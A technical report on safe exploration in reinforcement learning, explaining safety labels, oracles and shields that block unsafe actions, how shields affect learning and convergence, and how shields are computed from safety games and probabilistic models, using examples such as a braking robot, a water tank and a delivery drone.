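# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning with safety oracles and shields

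## Safe exploration, unsafe states and safety labels

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves its behaviour by acting, observing what happens and collecting a numerical reward. A failed attempt in a video game wastes a few seconds of computing time, but one with a helicopter or a gas turbine may destroy the machine and injure people nearby.

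### Learning by trial and error

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, the state of a robot driving down a corridor towards a wall could be its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Its actions are to speed up, hold its speed or brake, and it might earn a point for every metre it covers. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

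The transition probabilities and rewards are initially unknown to the agent, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. The random choice does not distinguish harmless actions from disastrous ones.

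Much of the theory of exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain informally that in such an environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it took off after a crash, and most physical systems would break long before an algorithm that relies on it had finished exploring them.

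### Why a penalty comes too late

Subtracting reward for harm, say 100 points each time the robot hits the wall, does nothing to prevent the first crash. An agent with no prior knowledge lowers its estimate of an action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the result. The penalty may not do much to prevent the second crash either. In the simplest algorithms, each estimate draws only on the estimate for the following state, so the effect of the penalty spreads back one step at a time, and the decision that made the crash unavoidable may lie many steps earlier.

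Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how well penalties prevent catastrophes. They defined certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The researchers then trained agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero. In Pong, the researchers attributed the remaining catastrophes to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. The agent had to keep entering the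 forbidden zone to relearn how bad it was.

Other experiments, though limited to small simulated tasks, also show that a rising reward curve is poor evidence of safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty for every crash into a wall. Its reward rose over time, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid world with lava in which an agent without protection settled at a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

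### Shaping, constraining and blocking

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides the responses to this problem into three families. The first shapes the reward, which is the penalty approach just described. The second adds a cost alongside the reward and constrains that cost. The third blocks unsafe actions at run time.

A constrained MDP keeps reward and cost separate. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. Lagrangian methods, a popular way to solve such problems, multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract it from the reward. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compares a shield with both reward shaping and a Lagrangian method. The reward-shaping agent received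 a fixed penalty for each broken rule, and the experimenters tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the one that led to the fewest violations. For the Lagrangian agent, each violation had a cost of 1, and the experimenters had to search over both the cost limit and the speed at which the weight changed. This kind of tuning is done by trial and error and relies on observing violations.

A limit on expected cost constrains only the average. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01 per episode (ignoring discounting), a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes satisfies the constraint. During training, even the average may exceed the limit. *ProSh* (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods allow an agent to converge towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy.

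The rest of this report focuses on blocking, in which something outside the learning algorithm checks each intended action and stops harmful ones before they are carried out. If the check is correct, it prevents harm even when the agent hasn't learned which actions are harmful or has forgotten, so the difficulty lies in making the check correct.

### The robot and the wall

An unsafe state is one in which the harm has already happened. For the robot, this means it is touching the wall. A check that looked only for unsafe states would be nearly useless, as a numerical example shows.

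Suppose the robot drives straight at the wall at 2 m/s, can brake at up to 1 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s. Braking to a stop from speed v at a rate b takes a distance of v²/(2b) and a time of v/b, which here are 2 m and 2 s, or 20 decisions. If the robot is 1.9 m from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but even if it brakes as hard as it can from there, it will reach the wall after about 1.55 s, moving at roughly 0.45 m/s.

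This is a dangerous state, meaning that no harm has occurred yet but nothing the agent does can rule it out any longer. In robotics this is called an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for a simple braking vehicle the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. At 4 m/s the robot would need 8 m to stop.

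When the outcome of an action is uncertain, a dangerous state does not always lead to harm. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone flying between buildings in wind that may push it off course. If every move available to the drone could crash it into a building, its state is dangerous, even though it may get through safely.

The safe set is a set of harmless states in which the agent can always choose an action that keeps it inside the set. For the robot, it contains every state with d > v²/2, because braking from such a state leaves the robot enough room to keep braking until it stops.

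Danger can also build up without any momentum. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues built a simplified gas turbine in which high fuel levels cause a "humming" that can damage the machine. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, though the humming can't fall below a small minimum, and the fuel level can change by only 0.05 per step. A step that arrives at fuel 0.9 and humming 1 earns a reward of about 3.2, well above the damage threshold of −1, so an agent that judged the state by its current reward would rate it as excellent. But damage is already unavoidable, because even if the controller cuts the fuel as much as it can at every step from there, the humming climbs to nearly 9 in six steps and the reward drops below the threshold.

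### Labels, oracles and shields

A safety label marks a state, or an action taken in a state, as "safe" or "unsafe". A safety oracle is any source of such labels, such as a mathematical model, a simulator, a trained classifier or a person watching the screen. Despite the name, oracles make mistakes. They can let an unsafe action through (a false acceptance) or block a safe one (a false refusal).

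An oracle has to judge what an action leads to as well as its immediate result, as the robot example shows. At 2.1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the robot is still in the safe set. If it holds its speed for one more step, it will be 1.9 m away and unable to stop in time. If it brakes, it will be 1.905 m away but moving at 1.9 m/s, and from that speed it needs only 1.805 m to stop. Both actions leave the robot in almost the same place without contact, but holding speed should be labelled "unsafe" and braking "safe". An oracle that checked only for contact on the next step would approve of holding speed until the gap had shrunk to about 0.2 m. Even if the robot braked from there, it would hit the wall at 1.9 m/s.

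A shield uses the labels to restrict or replace the agent's actions at run time. It can offer the agent only safe actions (pre-shielding) or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it (post-shielding). It may also need a backup policy, a fixed behaviour meant to bring the system to safety from its current state. For the robot, this is full braking. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests braking or landing as the fallback when a system has reached a state with no safe action left, though by then the backup policy may only reduce the harm.

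An oracle is local if it labels only states near the agent's current one, as a distance sensor with a braking rule does. Local oracles require much less knowledge than a full table of labels for every state of an MDP, but they fail when the agent must act to avoid harm before the harm comes into range. At 2 m/s, the robot needs a sensor range of about 2.2 m, because it takes 2 m to brake and may cover another 0.2 m between the moment the wall comes into range and the next decision. A sensor with a shorter range cannot protect the robot at that speed, however accurate it is. With a range of 1 m, the robot would have to stay somewhat below 1.4 m/s to allow for both braking and the delay.

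Saunders and colleagues faced the same limit, so they used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a person can prevent by stepping in just beforehand. Losing a point in Pong does not qualify, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier and an overseer would have to be good at the game to spot it.

A limited view is a bigger problem when obstacles move. According to *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, a robot with a limited field of view among unknown moving objects cannot in general be guaranteed to avoid every collision. The paper offers a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs.

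Moldovan and Abbeel objected to labelling states and actions at all. They argued that safety is a property of whole policies, and constructed a small MDP to prove it. One policy in it meets a required safety level of 0.8 and another always ends in a trap, yet both pass through the same state and take the same action there. The policies differ in how often they take risks. The objection is sound wherever "safe" allows some risk, because small risks add up over repeated actions. It does not apply when "safe" means that the agent can rule out harm entirely, because an agent that takes only such actions stays in the safe set however often it repeats them.

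Their own definition of safety also differs from the safe set. They require that an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. A skier resting in a valley with no lift can stay there unharmed, so the valley belongs to the safe set, but it does not meet their definition because the skier cannot return home.

### Where the approach came from

Roboticists restricted actions in this way before researchers in reinforcement learning did. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, had their robot consider only velocities from which it could still stop safely, and ran it at up to 95 cm/s among people and moving obstacles. Hans and colleagues introduced a safety function and a backup policy into reinforcement learning in 2008. In 2012 Moldovan and Abbeel formulated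 safe exploration as keeping the ability to return. They proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, and offered a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Among the latter they describe work by Geramifard and colleagues that already worked much like a shield, in that a function labels each intended action and a teacher's action replaces any that fails.

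The name "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues used shields to protect circuits too complex to verify in full. Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. Even if the designers can't verify the whole controller, a small added circuit can ensure that both roads never have a green light at once. The shield must correct a bad output immediately, without pausing the system, and otherwise interfere as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, applied the idea to learning agents in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018.

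That paper also states that all such methods depend on knowledge from outside the agent's own experience, without which the agent cannot avoid every undesirable state from the start. García and Fernández explain that an agent that relies on exploration alone must visit an undesirable state before it can label it as undesirable. Giving the agent some knowledge at the beginning, for example by having it imitate a careful teacher, is not enough, because later exploration will take it into states the teacher never showed. An agent could try to learn a model of its environment and build a shield from that, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that collecting the data for the model also requires exploration, and that some violations may be unavoidable.

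For the robot, the outside knowledge is its speed, its distance from the wall and its braking rate. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s², its true stopping distance at 2 m/s is 4 m, and an oracle that still assumes 1 m/s² will wrongly label states between 2 and 4 m from the wall as safe. Engineers can write such knowledge into a model by hand, draw it from a simulator, train a classifier on past failures or extrapolate it from measurements near places already known to be safe. The methods differ mainly in which of these sources they use and in what happens when the knowledge is wrong.

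## How a shield intervenes while an agent learns

We assume for now that every safety label is correct. Whether a shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action affects both what the agent does and what it learns. For example, the robot from the previous section is 2.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so braking is its only safe action. It earns a point for every metre it covers.

Let the robot learn by Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent adjusts the estimate:

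Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment.

### Removing unsafe actions in advance

A pre-shield labels speeding up and holding speed as unsafe and gives the agent a list containing only braking. The agent picks braking and earns 0.195 points for the 0.195 m the robot covers in this step. It then updates its estimate for braking. The robot carried out the action the agent chose, so it is clear which action earned the reward.

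In software, the list is usually a mask with one true-or-false entry per action, as in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. The mask should apply to the update as well as to the choice of action. If the maximum in the formula included blocked actions, the update would use estimated returns from actions the agent can never take, and no experience would correct those estimates.

Könighofer and colleagues point out that several popular algorithms, including deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), have versions that accept a mask. A pre-shield can be hard to add to an algorithm without such a version. Masks are also awkward for continuous actions, such as setting a motor voltage, because the shield cannot list every safe value.

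### Replacing an action afterwards

If the robot proposes to hold its speed, a post-shield labels this unsafe and sends the brake command instead. The robot again earns 0.195 points, and the agent receives the reward and the name of the substituted action.

A shield that replaces unsafe actions needs a rule for choosing the substitute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two common rules. The shield can pick a safe action at random, or it can use a failsafe controller, which is a backup policy. Only the failsafe controller is feasible when there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions. Other shields choose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, a method from control theory.

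Alshiekh and colleagues note that a post-shield works even with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and that the agent needs no information about the shield.

They also proposed a version that gives the agent more influence over the substitute action. The agent submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the robot submits "speed up, hold speed, brake" and only braking is safe, the shield brakes. The shield chooses an action itself only if none on the list is safe. A ranking also allows several updates in one step. If all three listed actions are unsafe, for example, the agent can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield chose.

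### Which action gets the reward

In the post-shielded step, the agent chose to hold its speed, but the 0.195 points came from braking. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a carelessly designed post-shield can disrupt the link between actions and rewards in this way, and they recommend tying the reward to the executed action. A Q-learning agent would therefore update its estimate for braking.

That leaves open what to do with the estimate for holding speed. The shield always blocks that action in this state, so the estimate keeps its initial value unless the agent updates it anyway. If that value is higher than the estimate for braking, the agent will keep proposing to hold its speed, and the shield will have to intervene every time.

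Alshiekh and colleagues considered two answers. Under both, the agent updates the executed action with the reward that followed.

The first answer is to punish the action the agent chose. The agent records a negative reward for holding speed at 2.1 m and learns not to propose it, without touching the wall. The shield still has to stay on after training, because the final policy is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. The agent was punished only for the unsafe actions it proposed, and a neural network may generalise badly from those to states the agent has rarely visited.

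The second answer is to give the chosen action the reward of its replacement. Holding speed then earns 0.195 points and leads to the same next state as braking, so the agent learns to value the two equally. This does no harm while the shield is in place, but if the final policy happens to favour holding speed, the agent will drive into the wall without the shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls a related effect "action aliasing". When a shield maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they produce identical returns, so the agent can't tell from the returns which unsafe action was closest to being safe.

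The learning algorithm also limits which action can be stored. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from actions their current policy produced. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such an algorithm must store the action it proposed, with the reward and next state that resulted from the shield's replacement. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions chosen by something other than its current policy, so it may store the replacement instead, as if an expert had demonstrated it. The advice to credit the executed action therefore suits off-policy algorithms better.

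A penalty can also depend on how far the shield had to change the action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtracted α‖u − u′‖² from the reward, where u is the proposed action, u′ is the corrected one and α is now the weight of the penalty. In their experiments, this worked better than the alternatives they tried. The penalty in principle leaves the best achievable return unchanged, because an agent can always avoid it by proposing the safe action. However, the weight does affect what the agent learns in practice, and the team cautions that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

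### Why a fixed shield preserves convergence

Some learning algorithms are proven to approach the best policy if they explore an MDP for long enough. This guarantee may not hold when a shield keeps overriding the agent.

Alshiekh and colleagues argue that it does, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Write φ(s, a) for the action that a post-shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. If a is safe, φ(s, a) is simply a. The agent then experiences these transition probabilities and rewards:

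P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r′(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Both depend only on the current state and the proposed action, as an MDP requires. In the new MDP, choosing "hold speed" at 2.1 m has the same effect as braking. A pre-shield also produces an MDP, one without the unsafe actions. Any algorithm that converges on every MDP therefore converges on these.

The argument holds only under certain conditions. If a shield chooses substitute actions at random, the probabilities must stay constant over time. Some shields also need a memory, for example to enforce a rule that a valve stay open for at least three seconds. The agent must then observe the shield's memory as well as the environment, because the same proposed action can have different effects depending on when the valve opened.

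Convergence does not guarantee a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a perfect safety filter, the control-theory counterpart of a shield. The filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. An optimal policy trained under this filter, and run with it afterwards, earns as much reward as the best policy that never causes harm. This is because the filter leaves every safe action available and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the agent has the same safe behaviours to choose from as it would without the filter.

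Real shields fall short of this ideal when they are conservative. If the robot can brake at 1 m/s² but its shield assumes 0.5 m/s², then at 2 m/s the shield will start braking about 4 m from the wall instead of about 2 m. The agent still converges, but to the best policy that the shield allows, which may move the robot more slowly than necessary. A shield also does not provide a proof of convergence for algorithms that lack one, as deep reinforcement learning algorithms generally do.

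The safety guarantee, by contrast, does not depend on convergence, but it requires each episode to start in the safe set. A shield can't keep a robot from hitting the wall if it starts 1.5 m away at 2 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore drew random starting states and discarded those from which their filter could find no safe course.

### When the shield changes

The argument fails if the shield changes during learning. Suppose the shield first assumes, cautiously, that the robot can brake at 0.5 m/s², and engineers correct this to 1 m/s² halfway through training. If the agent proposes holding speed when the robot is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, the shield makes it brake before the correction but lets it hold speed afterwards. The same state and action have different consequences at different times, so no single MDP describes all of training. An agent punished for holding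 speed at 3 m may also keep avoiding it long after the shield starts allowing it.

It can still be useful to change a shield during learning. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tighten when the agent approaches unsafe regions and relax as it becomes more proficient. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that grows as the agent collects data. The algorithm computes a larger candidate set of states, collects separate data to certify it, and adopts it as the new shield only if the test succeeds. The shield is therefore constant between accepted updates, and the convergence argument holds within each of these periods. If the updates eventually stop, the argument holds from then on, provided the agent still explores enough to revise its old estimates.

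### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on several small simulated tasks. In the first, a robot on a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall. They compared an unshielded Q-learning agent, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions, and a shielded agent that submitted three ranked actions and was penalised for those the shield corrected. Only the unshielded agents had negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster. Unlike the other two, the agent with the large penalty did not reach the maximum reward.

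The second grid measured 15×9 and contained another agent that circled the grid's centre. The researchers varied the shield's design, using one or three ranked actions, with or without a penalty for corrections. Only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path.

This result is weak evidence against penalties. A penalty for corrections should not change which path is best, so the other agents may have needed more than the 100 episodes shown. By contrast, Krasowski and colleagues later found that adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. Their comparison deserves more weight than a result from one small grid because it covered both tasks and five learning algorithms. It also found that replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than masking or projection.

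The remaining tasks used a single proposed action and no penalty. With a shield, the simulated car, which used deep Q-learning, took less time to learn to drive around its block and never crashed. In a task where the agent controlled the inflow of a water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. This held for both Q-learning and SARSA, a related on-policy algorithm. In a Pacman-like game on an 18×5 grid, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards because the shield kept it away from the ghost.

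A longer version of the paper adds the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player controls a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The agent learned no faster with the shield than without it.

These experiments showed that shielding could work with several kinds of learner, but they are a poor measure of how much it speeds up learning. Alshiekh and colleagues do not report how many training runs each curve is based on. The shielded agents in the grid worlds also had an advantage that has little to do with safety, because whenever an agent proposed an unsafe action, it updated at least two estimates in the same step, or up to four if it ranked three actions.

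### Faster learning and missing failures

Könighofer and colleagues published a more careful demonstration in November 2025. A learning agent flew a drone across a grid with buildings to deliver a package while a second drone moved through the same space. The shield treated the second drone as trying to cause a collision, so its guarantee held whatever that drone did. The agent used a masked version of PPO with default settings. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

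In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but the shielded agent never collided and converged much faster. Könighofer and colleagues attribute this to the shield taking over the difficult part of the task, avoiding the other drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports an even larger gap in another grid with an adversary. Its unshielded agent never learned to escape, and the number of times the adversary caught it kept rising throughout training.

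In both cases, only the shielded agent started with a model of the danger. The comparison shows how valuable that knowledge is, but not how much work it takes to obtain.

How much a shield helps also depends on how often the task leads an unshielded agent into danger. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs for each method. In the first task, the car earned more for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall, so seeking reward often led it towards the wall. A filter that checked each action by simulating what would follow made learning much faster and led to a higher final return than the same algorithm without a filter. In the second task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars. The shortest path often avoided the pillars anyway, and the filter sped up learning by less. This filter allowed no safety violations in either task. A second filter,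 which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some, but fewer than the unfiltered methods did.

Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states may help an agent generalise and learn its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. A post-shield can slow exploration further by overwriting the exploratory actions the agent chooses.

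Their second drone experiment shows that a shield can be too strict. In each cell of the grid, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shield blocked an action if the risk of a crash within 20 steps would exceed a threshold even with the safest possible flying afterwards. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the drone could still fly between the buildings, and the agent learned faster and collected more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, the drone had to fly around a building, and the agent ended with a lower reward.

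Timing is another problem. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most post-shields interrupt the agent only when it is about to take an unsafe action, and that the safe behaviour they then force on it may be far from the best. The robot's shield lets it approach the wall at full speed and then brakes hard, whereas a robot that planned ahead might have turned earlier. If the agent does not learn from these interruptions, it may keep trying unsafe actions that the shield has to override, which engineers call chattering.

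Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues saw this kind of conflict on a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. A controller trained without a filter followed its planned path poorly once they turned the filter on. A controller trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and followed the path better. Adding a shield only after training can therefore waste much of what the agent has learned, although it is safe if the shield is correct.

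The objection about missing failures matters less if the shield is permanent, because an agent doesn't need to know what a crash is like if it can never cause one. But if someone later removes the shield, the agent will need knowledge that the shield kept it from acquiring.

### Removing the shield after training

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach a goal in a simulated two-dimensional world with randomly placed obstacles. Some agents trained with a safety filter that corrected their actions, some with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which each agent reached its goal.

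| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent that had never had one. This is the danger in Alshiekh and colleagues' second answer. The filter had made unsafe proposals harmless, so the agent had no reason to stop making them, whereas the agent trained without a filter had been penalized when it collided.

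The penalty removed most of this dependence. It penalized the agent for how badly its proposed action broke the safety condition and for how far that action was from the corrected one. Even so, the failure rate of the agent trained with both the filter and the penalty rose from 1.0% to 7.3% when the filter was removed. That agent led the one trained with the penalty alone by 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agents' motion during training, the lead grew to about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up convergence.

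The researchers then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation with both methods and ran the physical robot without a filter. They left the filter out because noisy estimates of the robot's state make one hard to use and the robot has limited computing power. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 m high, on which a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled. Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for the physical robot, but the results from the simulated agents suggest that it would not be zero.

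Other researchers recommend leaving the shield on after training. Oh and colleagues prove optimality only for a policy and filter that run together, and they advise deploying the same pair that was trained. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive "touchdown" game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies are trained with the filter's corrections and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. An agent trained this way may rarely trigger its shield in tests, but without the shield it can still cause harm in the few cases where the shield would have stepped in.

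## Computing labels from a model of the environment

The previous section assumed that the safety labels were correct. If engineers have a finite-state model of the environment, a computer can calculate the labels before the agent starts to learn, and the shield only has to look them up. The labels rule out harm altogether if the model only lists what could happen, and limit the risk of harm if it also includes probabilities.

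### The safety game

Könighofer and colleagues describe the version without probabilities as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the results that the model allows for it. The agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state. For a drone, treating wind as an opponent covers the worst case the model allows, however unlikely.

To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards from the harm. It starts with the set D₀ of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set, whatever the agent does:

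Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : every action in s has at least one possible result in Dₖ}

The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the game. The states added along the way are the dangerous states. The states outside the final set form the safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is in the safe set.

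For example, Könighofer and colleagues place their delivery drone on a grid with a southwest wind. In one cell next to a building, the wind may push the drone northeast into the building whether it flies north or east, so the algorithm adds this cell to the set in the first round. In the second and third rounds, the algorithm adds other cells from which the wind can force the drone into a cell already in the set.

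### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. An agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry, so the level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres.

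The agent's task is to save energy. It doesn't know how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so it has to learn this by trial and error. The game can leave out energy because energy consumption doesn't affect safety.

A state of the game has to include the water level and the recent history of the valve. The researchers divided the level into 100 bands of one litre. The valve can be open or closed, and can have been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three, which gives six possibilities and 600 combinations overall. An error state for any broken rule and a "paradise" state for any tank behaviour that the model rules out bring the total to 602.

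We work backwards from an overflow, in whole litres. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, levels of 98 or higher are dangerous, because 2 litres may flow in while nothing flows out, filling the tank. If it has to stay open for two more seconds, levels of 96 or higher are dangerous for the same reason. Opening the valve at level 94 is therefore unsafe, because the level could reach 96 with two seconds still to go. Opening it at level 93 is safe, because three seconds of maximum inflow lead to 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres, and the agent can then close the valve. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93.

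When a tank is at level 94 with its valve closed, the only unsafe action is opening the valve. The state itself is safe, because the agent can leave the valve closed.

When the water level is low, closing the valve stops the inflow for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out. The tank could run dry if the valve closed at level 3, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4, so that at least 1 litre would remain. If the valve is already closed and the level gets too low, the shield opens it. The level can't fall any further after that, because the smallest possible inflow equals the largest possible outflow.

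Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second, and the shields for their other published experiments in less than seven seconds each. They also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that the agent's later choices cannot rule out.

### From "never" to "rarely"

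The safety game treats all possible disturbances alike, however unlikely they are. If a sensor fails once in a million readings, the environment in the game can make it fail every time, which may leave no safe action. Adding probabilities to the model helps because the shield can then allow actions with a small risk.

Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, where h is the look-ahead horizon. For an unsafe state, xₕ(s) is always 1. For any other state, x₀(s) is 0, and

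xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) xₕ₋₁(s′)

The sum over the possible next states s′ gives the risk of taking action a now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards, and the minimum is the risk of the safest action. A computer can work out x₁ for all states, then x₂, and so on, in time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

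Suppose that in the cell next to the building, each of the drone's actions succeeds with probability 0.95, and the wind moves the drone instead with probability 0.05. Flying north has a one-step risk of 5%, while flying east has a risk of 100% because the drone ends up in a building either way. The safety game rejects both actions, but a shield with ε = 0.05 and a horizon of one step would allow the drone to fly north.

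Many applications need a finite horizon because small risks accumulate. If the agent cannot avoid a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of harm within 1,000 steps is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number of steps grows. With an unlimited horizon, no action would count as safe. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

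Even then, bad luck can take the agent to a state where every action exceeds the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Its shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk in that state, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield always allows at least one action, but the absolute risk can be high. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a shield with δ = 0.5 will accept one with a risk of 80%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries some risk.

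The thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% in the windy-grid demonstration from the previous section were values of ε, with a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, and the 3% and 5% shields only made it keep slightly further away from the buildings. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. However, the probability of a crash during a flight can exceed 3% or 5% under these shields, because they apply the threshold afresh at every step.

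### How accepted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this gap in the guarantee with a chain of four decisions. At each one, the agent can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes harm 10% of the time. The safety rule limits the probability of harm over all four steps to 10%, so the agent can take B only once.

At the first decision, the shield calculates a 10% risk for B, assuming the agent takes A from then on. This is within the limit, so the shield allows B. If no harm occurs, the shield calculates the same risk at the second decision, because the calculation doesn't include past risks. An agent that takes B at all four decisions causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

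Blocking B would solve the problem here, but in other environments the same rule would leave the agent with no allowed actions, even where it could act safely. A shield could also record whether the agent has taken B and allow it only the first time. Könighofer and colleagues accept the gap instead. They object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of risks it has already survived.

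*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already stays within it. A shield for absolute safety can do both.

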